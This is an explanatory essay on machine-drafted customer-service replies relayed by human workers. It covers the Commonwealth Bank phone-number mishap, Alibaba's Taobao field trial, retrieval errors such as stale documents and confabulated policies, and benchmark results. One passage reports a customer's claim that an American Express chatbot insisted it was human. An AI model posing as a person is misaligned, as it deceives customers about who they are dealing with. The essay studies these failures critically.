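# The false human in the loop in customer service

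## How a support reply is written when software drafts it

Firms now use software in customer service in two ways. A chatbot answers the customer directly, while a drafting assistant suggests a reply, a diagnosis of the problem or a summary to a support worker, who can send, edit or ignore it. The second arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, because the software's output goes through a person whom the firm relies on to be able to stop or change it. Sometimes that person is there but would not have stopped anything, and the customer sees a worker's name on the reply either way.

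### A phone number from the Commonwealth Bank

A minor mishap at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia shows the arrangement failing in its simplest form. According to SmartCompany's *CBA Employee's ChatGPT Error Connects Customers to Wrong Business* (14 August 2025), a customer wanted the phone number of Secretlab, a gaming-chair maker. A bank employee asked the public version of ChatGPT and gave the customer the number it returned, which belonged to Secret Lab, a game development studio in Tasmania.

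The studio's co-founder, Paris Buttfield-Addison, told SmartCompany that the business had received more than 60 stray calls over several months and was planning to change its number. When the studio asked one caller where the number had come from, the caller named the bank, but the others may have got it elsewhere. hey.paris' *CBA has been naughty, and too reliant on their AI boyfriend*, the studio's own account, adds that the number was a director's and that the studio banked with Commonwealth. It also lists many laws and codes that the bank may have broken, though this is the author's own interpretation. The bank denied any privacy breach, saying the number was already public.

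A spokesperson told SmartCompany that the employee had "incorrectly used a publicly available AI tool" and that the search was not part of the bank's process. The bank added that no confidential information had gone to the chatbot. The bank trained its service staff on Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, but had given them no specific training on public chatbots before the incident.

By Buttfield-Addison's account, the bank's complaints specialist told him that the matter was fine because her personal ChatGPT had also given the studio's number for the chair company, and she sent him a screenshot as proof. Repeating the query explains why the employee got that answer, but it only tests whether ChatGPT gives the same number again, not whether the number is right. She could have checked it on the chair maker's own website.

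The bank had announced a partnership with OpenAI on 13 August, a day before the story ran, as Cyber Daily's *CBA partners with OpenAI for AI banking and anti-scam services* (2025) reported. By December, according to OpenAI's *Commonwealth Bank of Australia builds AI fluency at scale* (2025), the bank was rolling out the business version of ChatGPT to nearly 50,000 employees. In August it had not confirmed whether contact-centre staff would be among them. In its public statement, the bank faulted the employee's choice of tool. An approved tool would have fixed that problem but not the lack of checking. According to both published accounts, nobody tested the number before the customer received it.

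### From the customer's message to the send button

The bank employee went outside the normal process, but many support centres now use machine text routinely. The fullest public description of this practice comes from Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Taobao's after-sales chats, which deal with returns, refunds, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees.

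A Taobao customer with a problem first talks to a chatbot, which looks up the order history and offers solutions from a fixed set of actions. If none of them solves the problem, the customer can ask for a person, and the platform connects a support worker in the same chat window. The worker's screen has a sidebar with the customer's details, orders and earlier contacts, and a library of standard replies and procedures that the worker can search by keyword. The drafting assistant adds a box that the customer cannot see. In Ni and colleagues' example, the box has one line identifying the issue (the state of an exchange request) and another proposing a next step (hurrying the exchange along). The worker can send the suggestion unchanged with one click, copy it into the chat and revise it, or write something else.

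The customer sees none of this. A sample chat in the same study opens with "you are connected to your service representative Henry", and every reply after that is presented as Henry's, whether Henry typed it or clicked on a suggested reply.

Henry is also busy. Workers in the study had on average 2.7 chats open when a new one started. They took about 36 seconds to identify the problem, and a whole chat lasted just under eight minutes, including time spent waiting for sellers or back-office systems to approve a solution. Any check of the draft has to fit into that time. Alibaba's logs record whether workers sent a draft unchanged, which they did about three times as often as they sent an edited one, but this is poor evidence of whether they checked it. A worker may compare a draft carefully with the order and then send it unchanged, or soften the greeting without looking at the substance.

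The Commonwealth Bank has since built a similar process. Tarre (2026), in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*, reported in July that the bank's new service platform handles more than two million conversations a month. Microsoft, which built the platform with the bank and has an interest in praising it, describes the sequence in *How Commonwealth Bank and Microsoft are reimagining the future of customer service*. Software works out what the customer wants and sends simple questions to a chatbot. Regulated matters such as fraud disputes follow a fixed script. Sensitive conversations go to a person, who receives the full context while the assistant keeps supplying summaries and possible responses. Staff can also ask the assistant to find answers and policies, so the bank now provides an official version of the lookup it called a mistake in 2025. This version draws on the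 bank's own policies, which are a much better source than a public chatbot's guess at a phone number, but that doesn't mean anyone checks the assistant's output.

At Bankwest (2026), an Australian digital bank that serves about 60% of its customers by chat, a worker likewise takes over from the chatbot with a machine-written summary of the conversation. The worker then sees suggestions in real time and can choose from relevant replies that the bank has written in advance. The bank has announced that it will next add software that matches each enquiry to the relevant policy and immediately recommends a response. The worker would then start with a machine's account of what the customer said, its choice of the policy that applies, and its recommended reply.

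### Three ways machine text gets a person's name

**Sending a suggested draft.** This is how Taobao does it, and large software suppliers sell ready-made versions. Salesforce's Einstein Service Replies generates new suggestions each time a customer sends a chat message, and the worker can post one directly, edit it or mark it as unhelpful. The material comes largely from the knowledge base, the firm's store of policies, procedures and product facts. According to Salesforce's training material for administrators, the firm can attach knowledge articles or uploaded files, and the software adds relevant information from them to the prompt, the text that the language model works from. Oracle's *Enable Email Draft Response Generation for Service Requests Using AI* describes the same process for email. The firm sets the draft's length to small, medium or large, and Oracle recommends small. Oracle's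 feature uses only articles that are open to everyone, so a worker who can read restricted ones may know of a rule that the draft could not have included.

**Asking a chatbot.** The worker asks a chatbot a question and passes on the answer. The chatbot may be public, as in the Commonwealth Bank case, or the firm's own. In Microsoft's contact-centre software, an "Ask a question" tab is open beside the worker's screen from sign-in, and the worker does not need to search for anything. Microsoft's instructions call the generated text a suggestion and make the worker responsible for reviewing and editing it. This puts the blame for errors on the worker without providing a way to check the text. This route also requires the worker to restate the customer's problem as a question, so the chatbot never receives any detail the worker leaves out. If the chatbot is public, the firm also cannot choose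 its sources and may never learn that the worker used it.

**Reading out a summary of the knowledge base.** A worker on the telephone asks the software for the returns policy, gets a condensed version of the article and reads it to the customer. According to Microsoft's *Manage knowledge in Dynamics 365 Contact Center*, the same articles can supply both the customer's self-service pages and the worker's screen, and staff can query them in ordinary language instead of searching. This helps keep answers consistent, as Microsoft says, but it also means that a customer who gives up on the chatbot and insists on a person may hear that person read out a second software summary of the same article.

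The same panel can both answer questions and summarise articles, so these last two routes overlap in practice. Checking an answer depends on whether it has a source document and whether the worker can open it. The Commonwealth Bank employee had a number but, as far as the published accounts show, no source for it. A summary usually has a source article. Some firms can now skip the summary and tag articles for display to workers in full, as Microsoft's *Enhancing verbatim responses for Copilot ask a question* (2026) announced in February. The full article shows workers the exceptions, but they need time to read them.

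### Relay, nominal check, real check

To relay an answer is to pass it on without checking whether it is true or fits the customer's case. The word describes how a worker handles a single answer, and it can apply to someone who is trying to help, as the Commonwealth Bank employee was.

Whether a check works depends on the worker's conditions as well as the worker. A nominal check is a review that exists on paper or on screen but would not have stopped a wrong answer. In a real check, the reviewer can recognize a wrong answer and has the information, time and permission to change it.

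*Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a University of Kent blog post about student support, proposes nearly the same test, which is whether the person can recognise that the system has gone wrong and has a clear way to put it right. It gives the hypothetical example of a member of staff who sees a summary, a drafted response and three options (approve, edit or refer). Dozens of cases are waiting, and approving is the quickest way through them. The workflow diagram would still show a human decision. The question above is a little stricter because it concerns what the person would have done, and someone with the knowledge, time and authority to correct a reply may still send it without reading it.

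To see how the test applies, suppose a customer asks a shop whether they can return an opened item after 30 days. The software drafts a reply that answers yes, but the shop's policy excludes opened items.

A shop can have a human in the loop on paper even when the worker has little chance of correcting the draft. If the worker sees only the draft and a short summary of the chat, and the summary leaves out the word "opened", even careful reading won't reveal the error. If the policy is one click away but two other customers are waiting for a reply, the worker may not have time to read it. In another shop, the worker knows the rule by heart but needs a supervisor's approval to depart from the recommended answer, and the supervisor is busy.

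Whether a support worker is a real check on a draft depends on the kind of error. Anyone would notice a draft that addressed the customer by the wrong name, but a worker would notice that a confident, courteous yes contradicts the returns policy only if they knew the relevant clause or had a reason to look it up.

A chatbot that poses as a person is a different case. Asianet Newsable's *AI Chatbot Pretends To Be Human, Customer Exposes It* reports one customer's unverified claim that an American Express chatbot, using the name David, insisted it was human until the customer got it to write a haiku. A relayed reply, unlike the replies in that story, comes from a real worker. A customer who asked "are you human?" would get an honest yes, but would not learn whether anyone had considered the support reply.

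If the shop's policy instead accepted opened items after 30 days, the same draft, approved with the same careless click, would do no harm. The customer would get a correct answer, probably sooner than a careful worker could have written it. Drafts can also do good on average. In the Alibaba trial, access to the assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, though it had no significant effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. A rule that staff must labour over every reply would lose some of that benefit and, according to the Kent post, probably wouldn't improve safety, because people who have to approve hundreds of low-risk recommendations soon stop looking closely at any of them.

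The worker's involvement gives both the customer and the shop false assurance. The customer with the opened item sees a worker's name, may assume someone has looked at the case, and pays to post the item back without reading the returns page. The shop may see no need for another safeguard because a person is already in the process. Both are relying on a check that would have let the wrong yes through as easily as the right one, and the two replies look identical from outside.

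## How wrong answers get into drafts and summaries

A drafting assistant builds a reply in three steps. It collects the conversation and whatever records the firm has on the customer, searches the knowledge base for passages that seem relevant, and passes all of this to a language model, which writes the reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Any step can introduce an error, and the worker sees only the finished text.

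One invented case illustrates all the errors below. A customer writes that her dishwasher has started leaking after 20 months and asks whether the repair is free. The maker's policy is to repair registered machines for free for two years.

### How the software finds its material

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the company's support assistant works. LinkedIn splits its help articles and product documentation into passages and tags each document with a product, a locale and a date. It runs each query through two searches, one that matches words and one that compares meanings, so a query about "water on the floor" can find an article about leaks. The software then re-sorts the results by relevance, and the assistant writes its answer from them.

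A search like this ranks passages by how close they are to the query and, unless the firm sets a cut-off, returns the closest ones even when none answers the question. The results also depend on the software interpreting the enquiry correctly. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) warns that a wrong decision in contact-centre software can pass irrelevant evidence to the model that writes the answer.

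The software can search again if the first results fall short, but this takes time. In *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills*, Bako, Min and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for Airbnb's support staff that ran about five searches per case, opened about six articles and then drafted step-by-step guidance. The tool took around 90 seconds per case, compared with eight or nine seconds for Airbnb's existing assistant.

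### Passages that are out of date or about something else

Say the dishwasher maker extended its guarantee from one year to two last spring, but the old article is still in the knowledge base. The draft tells the customer she must pay, and a worker who clicks on the citation finds an article that matches the draft. To notice the error, the worker would have to find the newer article or already know about the change. The draft gives no hint that the guarantee has changed unless the software shows the article's date.

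Outdated documents easily mislead language models. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They took questions that a model answered correctly unaided and added the superseded guidance. This turned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's into wrong ones. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Those are older open models, but a single outdated document also turned 74 of the newer GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers into wrong ones. The problem is probably worse with a firm's internal policies, because the model has seldom seen them in training and has no correct answer to begin with.

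In the same study, dates on the documents helped only a little, but with an explicit statement of when the old guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases. Few drafts can benefit from this if nobody has written the expiry date into the article. Search doesn't reliably filter out old material either. In the tests in *HoH* (2025), it returned outdated passages more than half the time. LinkedIn limits its searches to the latest snapshot of its content, but this removes an old article only if someone has withdrawn it at the source.

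A passage can also be current but cover another product or country. The maker may guarantee washing machines for five years, or have different terms in Ireland. The words "your washing machine" in a draft could alert the worker to the mistake, but "your appliance is covered for five years" would not. The worker would have to open the article and compare the products and countries it covers with the order. Tags like LinkedIn's should prevent many of these mix-ups, though a tag that records only the language won't distinguish Ireland from Britain.

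A model may guess wrong when a request is unclear. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on requests from simulated customers of an invented bank. One customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus without naming a type of account, and many models assumed she meant credit cards. Unwarranted assumptions and inefficient searching together made up about 23% of the failures. In the Airbnb test, the only guidance that failed was for the wrong phase of a procedure, and the case notes didn't make clear which phase applied.

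### Conditions and facts that go missing

The model may have the right passage and still leave out a condition. "Your dishwasher is under two years old, so the repair is free" omits the requirement to register the machine, and a reader would need the full article to notice. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists dropped qualifiers, lost negations and facts attached to the wrong entity among the errors to look for in machine summaries of financial texts. All of these can leave a sentence that is complete and makes sense.

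In other cases the draft applies the policy correctly to an incomplete record. Suppose the customer never registered the dishwasher but bought a five-year repair plan in a shop whose sales system doesn't feed the support record. The draft refuses a free repair, and nothing in it shows that the plan is missing from the record. To find out about the plan, the worker would need to open the shop's system or ask the customer.

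The reverse error is to accept a customer's word over the record. In one task set by Shi and colleagues, the simulated customer claimed that the bank had approved all her disputes and asked for the money. Many models went ahead without checking, although the system had shown that a dispute was still under review. A worker could catch the error by opening the dispute, if the draft gave any reason to doubt the claim.

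### Confabulated policies and recycled summaries

The customer then asks whether the maker will pay for her damaged floor. No article covers this, so the search returns the closest ones, perhaps on repairs and delivery damage. The model may write that the firm reimburses up to £200 on receipt of photographs, because firms often have rules like that and the sentence fits the context. A fluent statement with no basis in the model's sources is called confabulation or, by most researchers, hallucination.

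Retrieval reduces confabulation but doesn't eliminate it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, attributes what remains partly to passages that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. To catch the invented £200 rule, the worker would have to search the knowledge base and find nothing, which takes longer than confirming a rule that exists. A missing citation would be a warning, but the software may well cite the article on delivery damage even though the rule isn't in it.

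Machine summaries can carry an error from one contact to the next. Suppose the customer had asked the chatbot how to register her dishwasher, and the summary recorded that she had registered it. Where workers start from a machine-written summary of the chat, as they do at the bank Bankwest, the worker would read that error first and would have to open the original conversation to find the mistake. If the error stays in the customer's record, the next drafting assistant will treat it as a fact. A label marking the text as a machine summary would help, but it disappears if someone pastes the text into the case notes.

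*FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often such statements are wrong. Of 410 one-sentence machine claims about why customers did or felt something, 65 had no adequate support in the conversation. The conversations were synthetic, and the researchers had removed claims on which people could reasonably disagree. They work for Cresta, which sells software that analyses contact-centre conversations. Even experts found the claims hard to check. Before they had detailed guidelines, two annotators scored only 0.28 for agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

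Airbnb's tool has a sensible precaution against recycling a model's text as evidence. A language model wrote an index of about 2,700 pages to help the tool find articles, but the tool may quote only the original articles. A stronger model checked all 3,168 links from the index to the articles and found that about 4% were broken, irrelevant or poorly supported. A bad link can make the tool miss an article.

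### Why good prose and real citations are not enough

A language model writes by choosing words that are likely to come next, and "two years" and "five years" fit equally well into a sentence about a guarantee. *HALoGEN* (2025) found that modern models seldom make grammatical errors in summaries. Their errors commonly include wrong names and wrong statements about the people or things named.

Fluency is evidence of accuracy only if correct drafts are more fluent than wrong ones. Once a worker sees that a draft reads well, the odds that it is right are the earlier odds multiplied by P(reads well | right) / P(reads well | wrong). If nearly all drafts read well, both probabilities are close to 1 and the odds barely change. If the assistant is right nine times in ten, a draft that reads well still has about a nine in ten chance of being right.

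A citation is better evidence if the passage supports the claim. Public chatbots may invent the web address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 4.8% of the addresses given by models with web search were fabricated, as were 10.7% of those given by research tools that search in many steps. A link that doesn't open is easy to notice, but someone has to read a real article on guarantees to discover that it doesn't mention floors.

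The Airbnb test shows that genuine quotations can still leave out part of a procedure. The tool's code rejected any quotation that did not appear word for word in the cited article, so all 1,769 quotations were genuine. Yet they were enough to reconstruct the approved procedure in only 110 of 132 cases, or 83.3%. The guidance matched what experienced staff had approved in 131 cases. The missing piece was usually a step that experienced staff knew but nobody had written down. A worker who can't find a source therefore can't conclude that the draft is wrong, and a new worker has no way to tell an unwritten rule from an invented one.

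### How often the software is wrong

The best-known public tests of support work under written rules are the tau-bench family, in which a language model handles requests from a simulated customer. The hardest setting discussed here is the bank in *τ-Knowledge*, which has 698 documents. An average task draws on 18.6 of them and takes 9.5 actions. In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first attempt.

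That score is now out of date. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a later update from the company behind the benchmark, reports that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of tasks on the first attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking, Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3% at the start of December 2026, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The best score has roughly doubled, though test conditions may differ between the organisations, and the leading model still fails almost half the tasks.

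Better search alone wouldn't close the gap. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best score in March was 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5. The rules interact in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the bank automatically refuses a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, so a model fails if it files a customer's dispute before requesting the higher limit.

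Leading models do much better on the older airline, retail and telecom tasks, where Sierra reports scores above 80%. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, warns that the original still contains invalid tasks and combines scores in a way that makes some models look better than they are.

These percentages don't measure how often replies are wrong. One wrong action fails a whole banking task, and most customers ask for something simpler than these tasks. But the benchmark scores the final state of the bank's database, so a model could tell the customer something false and still pass if the account ended up right.

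In August 2026, Wang and colleagues reported on LinkedIn's support assistant, which answers customers directly and ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. They found at least one unsupported claim in 4.8% to 6.2% of replies from ordinary retrieval set-ups and in fewer than 0.1% from the full system. They replayed 100 interactions several times and used GPT-4.1 to judge the replies. On another sample of 100 chats, LinkedIn's automatic evaluation agreed with human labels 87% of the time, which is too low to establish an error rate below 0.1%.

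The LinkedIn measure also counts a claim as supported if it matches the retrieved article, even if the article is out of date. Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to instructions to prioritize retrieved text over the model's own knowledge. Such instructions make confabulation less likely, but Ahmed and colleagues found that telling a model to follow its documents made outdated ones more harmful. A firm that gives these instructions therefore depends more on keeping its articles up to date.

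Airbnb's figures, published in October 2026, come from Claude Opus 4.7, again with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Bako and colleagues acknowledge that some of the near-perfect match with approved guidance may reflect generally sensible advice, and they assume a person reviews every case. When they replaced the tool's index with the company's production search service, run by a fixed script, the guidance matched in 96.2% of cases but the quotations were sufficient in only 59.8%. Neither result is the error rate of the assistant Airbnb's staff normally use, because the experimental tool is far slower and the script is a different system.

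The published figures are an even weaker guide for any other firm, because so much depends on its own knowledge base. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) gave a small model academic multiple-choice questions. It scored 42.3% without any articles, 98.6% with accurate ones and 27% with fluent but false ones. The model and the questions stayed the same throughout, so the differences came from the articles. The researchers had written the articles from the questions, so real knowledge bases will rarely produce such extremes.

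An average accuracy rate can also hide errors concentrated in one type of question. If most of a dishwasher maker's customers ask about opening hours, its assistant could answer 98% of questions correctly and still get nearly every question about guarantees wrong.

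## What support workers do with the drafts

Whether a wrong draft reaches the customer depends on what the worker does with it. The best evidence comes from the Alibaba trial. Two other field studies give fewer details about the drafts but help show who gains from them.

### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba ran the experiment on Taobao from 23 January to 19 February 2024. The 5,940 support workers in it had been in the job for less than a year, most for four or five months. Alibaba gave the drafting assistant's suggestions to 2,895 of them, chosen at random, and the other 3,045 kept the standard tools. The suggestions came from software built on Qwen, Alibaba's language model, and covered only the opening of the chat, when the worker identifies the problem and proposes a solution. After that, workers followed the platform's fixed procedures as before.

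Random assignment should make the two groups alike in everything except the software. Ni and colleagues, two of whom work for Alibaba, compared the groups on 24 measures from before the launch and found no significant differences. Their data cover about 2.56 million chats and 390,000 customer ratings. Those totals appear to include the four weeks before the launch, since about 1.43 million of the chats took place then. Workers with access handled 543,651 chats during the trial.

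### Access and use

Workers could ignore the suggestions, and mostly did, so the effect of having the software differs from the effect of using it. The effect of having it is the difference between all workers who had the software, including those who never used it, and all workers who didn't have it. Economists call this the intention-to-treat effect, and it is what a manager can expect from switching the software on.

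The effect of use is harder to measure. Comparing chats with and without a suggestion would mislead, because workers with lower ratings used the suggestions more, and the software would get the blame for their ratings. Ni and colleagues instead scaled up the effect of access. Having the box raised the average rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. On the days with ratings, it also raised the share of chats in which workers used a suggestion by 22.8 percentage points. If access affects ratings only through use, then going from no use to use in every chat raises the rating by

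0.042 / 0.228 ≈ 0.184 points.

The assumption seems reasonable here, since workers who had the box but never used it showed no significant change. The larger figure applies only to workers who used the suggestions because they had access, and it is the effect of using one in every chat. Few workers used them that often, so 0.042 better reflects what Taobao's customers got.

### Sent, edited or ignored

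On an average working day, a worker with access to suggestions sent one unedited in 21.9% of chats and edited in 7.0%. These averages weight quiet and busy days equally. Counted by chat, the shares are 17.1% and 4.4%, so workers used no suggestion in nearly four out of five chats. When they did use one, they sent it unedited about four times in five.

Ni and colleagues report that 17.9% of the workers with access never used the suggestions and 6.2% used them in every chat. Use of unedited suggestions rose steadily over the four weeks, while use of edited ones stayed about level. The researchers attribute the rise in overall use to growing familiarity, but the logs don't show whether workers had learned which suggestions to trust or had stopped reading them closely.

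Many suggestions gave the worker little to edit. About one in nine was a stock phrase, such as "How may I help you?" or a general mention of after-sales support. Customers could also correct some mistakes themselves. A customer who wanted a refund would probably object to an offer to speed up the exchange, but would be much less likely to notice an error about the refund rules.

The time workers took to decide is a better clue. They accepted or rejected a suggestion in six to eight seconds on average, which is long enough to read two lines and glance at the order in the sidebar, but probably not to open a policy and find the relevant clause.

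Ni and colleagues also looked at whether workers avoided suggestions about the wrong kind of problem. At the end of each chat, the worker has to record a category, such as refund or repair. The researchers used keywords to sort the suggestions into the same categories. Workers used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched the final category and 19.1% of those that didn't. The workers with the best earlier ratings were hardly more selective, using 19.7% of the matching suggestions and 15.5% of the others.

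If workers had reliably screened out mismatches, the second figure would have been close to zero. But a mismatch is only a rough stand-in for an error. The researchers counted stock phrases as mismatches unless the customer was making contact for the first time, and a line about the courier may be useful whatever the category. The measure also misses suggestions that name the right problem but propose the wrong remedy. A worker misled by a wrong diagnosis might record the wrong category, which would then count as a match. Researchers can't use these figures to calculate a catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that reviewers stop or correct, because they would need to know which drafts were wrong, as they do in experiments with planted errors.

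Five months after the trial, 834 workers answered an anonymous survey that Alibaba ran itself. Some were from outside the trial, since almost a fifth of respondents had worked there for more than two years. About 47% said they sometimes followed the suggestions, 42% often and 5% always. Two-thirds said they tended to follow them at busy times, but in the trial logs, a given worker was slightly less likely to use a suggestion when they had more chats open. Of the 35 top-ranked workers who wrote a comment, about half raised concerns about accuracy.

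### Better ratings, same number of repeat contacts

Access to the suggestions cut the time to identify the problem by 8.2%, or about three seconds, and shortened the whole chat by 1.1%, or about six seconds. The share of rated chats that got only one or two stars fell by 1.2 percentage points, from 35%. The average rating rose by 0.042, equivalent to one extra star in every 24 rated chats.

About 38% of customers came back with the same problem within three days, and the estimated effect of access on that share was zero. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an average change of more than about half a percentage point in either direction.

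Ni and colleagues' explanation is that the software changed the conversation but not the remedies. Alibaba's procedures, which determine what a worker may offer, stayed the same. A customer whose refund depended on the seller got a quicker reply but still had to wait for the seller. Workers who used the suggestions answered faster, even at the end of the chat, when the software no longer offered any, and they sent a larger share of the messages. Customers wrote less, sent fewer pictures and gave more short replies such as "okay".

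Ni and colleagues take the shorter messages and missing pictures as a sign that customers had less work to do. That may be so, but the study can't show whether customers no longer needed to explain or just no longer got round to it. A photograph of a damaged parcel is also evidence, and without it a worker has one less chance to notice that the draft is wrong.

Neither measure shows whether the answer was correct. If the worker sends the shop's draft that wrongly accepts the opened item, the customer gets a prompt, friendly reply, gives it five stars and posts the parcel. The shop refuses the parcel a week later, but the chat still counts as a success on both its rating and the three-day measure. Had the worker corrected the draft, the customer might have given one star and come back the next day to argue. Also, only about 15% of customers left a rating, although access to the suggestions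 didn't affect how many did.

The same caution applies when a company claims that customers rate machine-drafted replies approved by staff higher than replies staff write unaided. Customers may have liked the tone or the speed. Unless the company assigned enquiries at random, the software may have been given easier ones. Even a fair comparison wouldn't show how many wrong drafts the staff had stopped.

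### Why the best-rated workers did worse

The effect differed greatly between workers. Ni and colleagues divided them into fifths by their customer ratings from before the trial. The figures below are for workers with access, and the last column is the researchers' estimate of the effect of access.

| Fifth, by earlier ratings | Share of chats with a suggestion used | Average rating before | Change during the trial | Estimated effect of access |
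|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39.3% | 2.18 | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second | 25.3% | 2.88 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Middle | 21.9% | 3.27 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | 3.64 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest | 18.3% | 4.01 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

Among the highest fifth of workers, access also raised the share of customers who came back within three days by 0.9 percentage points. No other group had a significant change in repeat contacts. The estimated effect of use on the top workers' ratings is far larger, a fall of 1.5 points, but this estimate is for a top worker who uses a suggestion in every chat. These workers used suggestions in fewer than one in five chats.

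The top fifth of workers used suggestions less than half as often as the lowest fifth and took no longer to decide on them. Their replies slowed down only later in the chat, once the suggestions had stopped. This evidence doesn't support the idea that good workers got lazy and let the software think for them. Greater use of the tool was also associated with more customers returning within ten minutes and with more time spent in other open chats, although the estimate for time in other chats was not statistically significant. Ni and colleagues think the software disrupted a routine that these workers had developed for handling several customers at once. They call the evidence suggestive because workers chose when to switch between chats.

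Some of the pattern may be due to chance. Each worker had only about 37 customer ratings on average in the four weeks before the trial, so some workers in the highest fifth had probably been lucky and some in the lowest unlucky. Both groups would then drift back towards the middle even without the new software, an effect called regression to the mean. Comparing each fifth with the same fifth of the control group would remove this effect, but the published regression lists no term for that comparison. Its estimates are also close to the workers' own before-and-after changes, as the table shows.

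The huge gain among the lowest-ranked workers and the loss among the highest-ranked may therefore both be overstated. Ni and colleagues say their results hold when they sort workers by other measures, such as speed, which suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation. The average results for all workers don't have this problem because they don't depend on sorting.

### More chats per hour in technical support

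Taobao's chats are short and the remedies are largely fixed. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied harder work, technical support for small American businesses that use a large company's software. Most of the 5,172 workers were in the Philippines, and a typical chat lasted about 40 minutes. The company gave 1,636 of them an assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents, introducing it in stages, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. A later draft of the study identifies the underlying model as GPT-3, which is now very old.

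Managers decided who got the assistant and when, so this was not a randomised experiment. The researchers compared the change in each worker's results with the change among colleagues who didn't have the assistant at the time. They found effects of similar size among 22 workers whom the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot.

With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour, an increase of 0.30 from a base of 1.97. Each chat took 8.5% less time, and workers handled more chats at once. The share of chats that ended in a resolution rose 1.3 percentage points from 82%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Customer satisfaction, measured as the percentage who would recommend the worker minus the percentage who would not, did not change. The gain therefore came from handling more chats at roughly the same average quality.

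Workers followed 38% of the suggestions on average. This figure can't be compared with Alibaba's, which is based on chats rather than individual suggestions. It also includes cases where the worker typed something very similar to the draft, and it doesn't separate edited from unedited replies. Workers followed more suggestions over time, and those who were most reluctant at first went from below 20% to about half by the fifth month.

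As at Alibaba, the weakest workers gained most. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more per hour than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction had small but significant falls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested for regression to the mean and found that workers at every skill level had become more productive. The test covered only problems resolved per hour, so it doesn't settle whether the small falls in quality were real.

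Their explanation for those falls is closer to over-reliance than the one for Alibaba. Suggestions may distract skilled workers, or tempt them to settle for an easy reply instead of working out a better one. The software company's top workers did follow more suggestions over time. Both explanations could be right, since a Taobao worker handles several short chats at once and a technical support worker works through a long diagnosis. However, neither study tested its explanation directly.

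### What novices gain

The best argument for drafting assistants is that they can help inexperienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year, so a customer will often reach someone new. A new worker may not know which questions to ask or which cause of a problem is most likely. The software company's supplier had trained its assistant on past chats, labelled by how they turned out and by whether the worker was a top performer, so the assistant could offer a beginner the kind of reply an experienced colleague would have given.

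The results fit this account. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it. The gains were largest on relatively rare problems, which workers had had little practice solving. When the assistant broke down, workers who had been using it still did better than before they had it, so they seem to have learned from it. Customers also became more polite and asked for a supervisor less often. The assistant gave no suggestion when it had too little training data for the situation, which probably spared workers some bad drafts.

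Without drafts, a customer with a rare problem would usually still get a novice, who might also be wrong and would take longer to answer. A firm that removed the drafts to avoid relayed errors could easily end up with more errors overall.

A third study found a similar advantage for newer staff. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas followed 138 support workers through more than 250,000 conversations in a year-long experiment. Workers who received suggested replies answered 22% faster, and the estimated reduction for a hypothetical worker on the first day was about 70%. Their messages also scored higher for information, solutions and especially empathy when the researchers used language models to rate them.

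The company gave workers access at different times between January and November 2021, until everyone had it. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* reports that a worker's experience, workload and earlier speed did not predict when they got access, as one would expect if the timing was random. But with only 138 workers, this check could miss a moderate difference. Customers' sentiment improved more when the worker had less than the median experience of 190 days. For more experienced workers, the improvement was not statistically significant.

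Sentiment is closer to a rating than to a record of whether the problem was solved. For example, the assistant helped workers answer repeated complaints quickly, but those customers' sentiment barely improved, because the cause was often something like a recurring delivery fault that no reply could fix. Customers who had just come from a failed chatbot suspected that a very fast reply was from another bot, and their mood improved when the reply took longer.

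*Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, a field study by Zhang and Narayandas at a meal-delivery company, found that the software improved the mood of people who worked only on chats, especially newer and weaker performers. People who also worked in other channels, where they had no help from it, felt worse.

The case for giving drafts to novices depends on the drafts being better than what novices would write themselves. In the technical support study, workers who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained about 25% in productivity, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the workers. But if beginners gain by following good drafts, the same habit will lead them to send bad ones, which they are the least likely to recognise. None of the three studies recorded how many drafts were wrong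 or how many of those reached a customer, so the gains they report could occur even where workers barely check the drafts.

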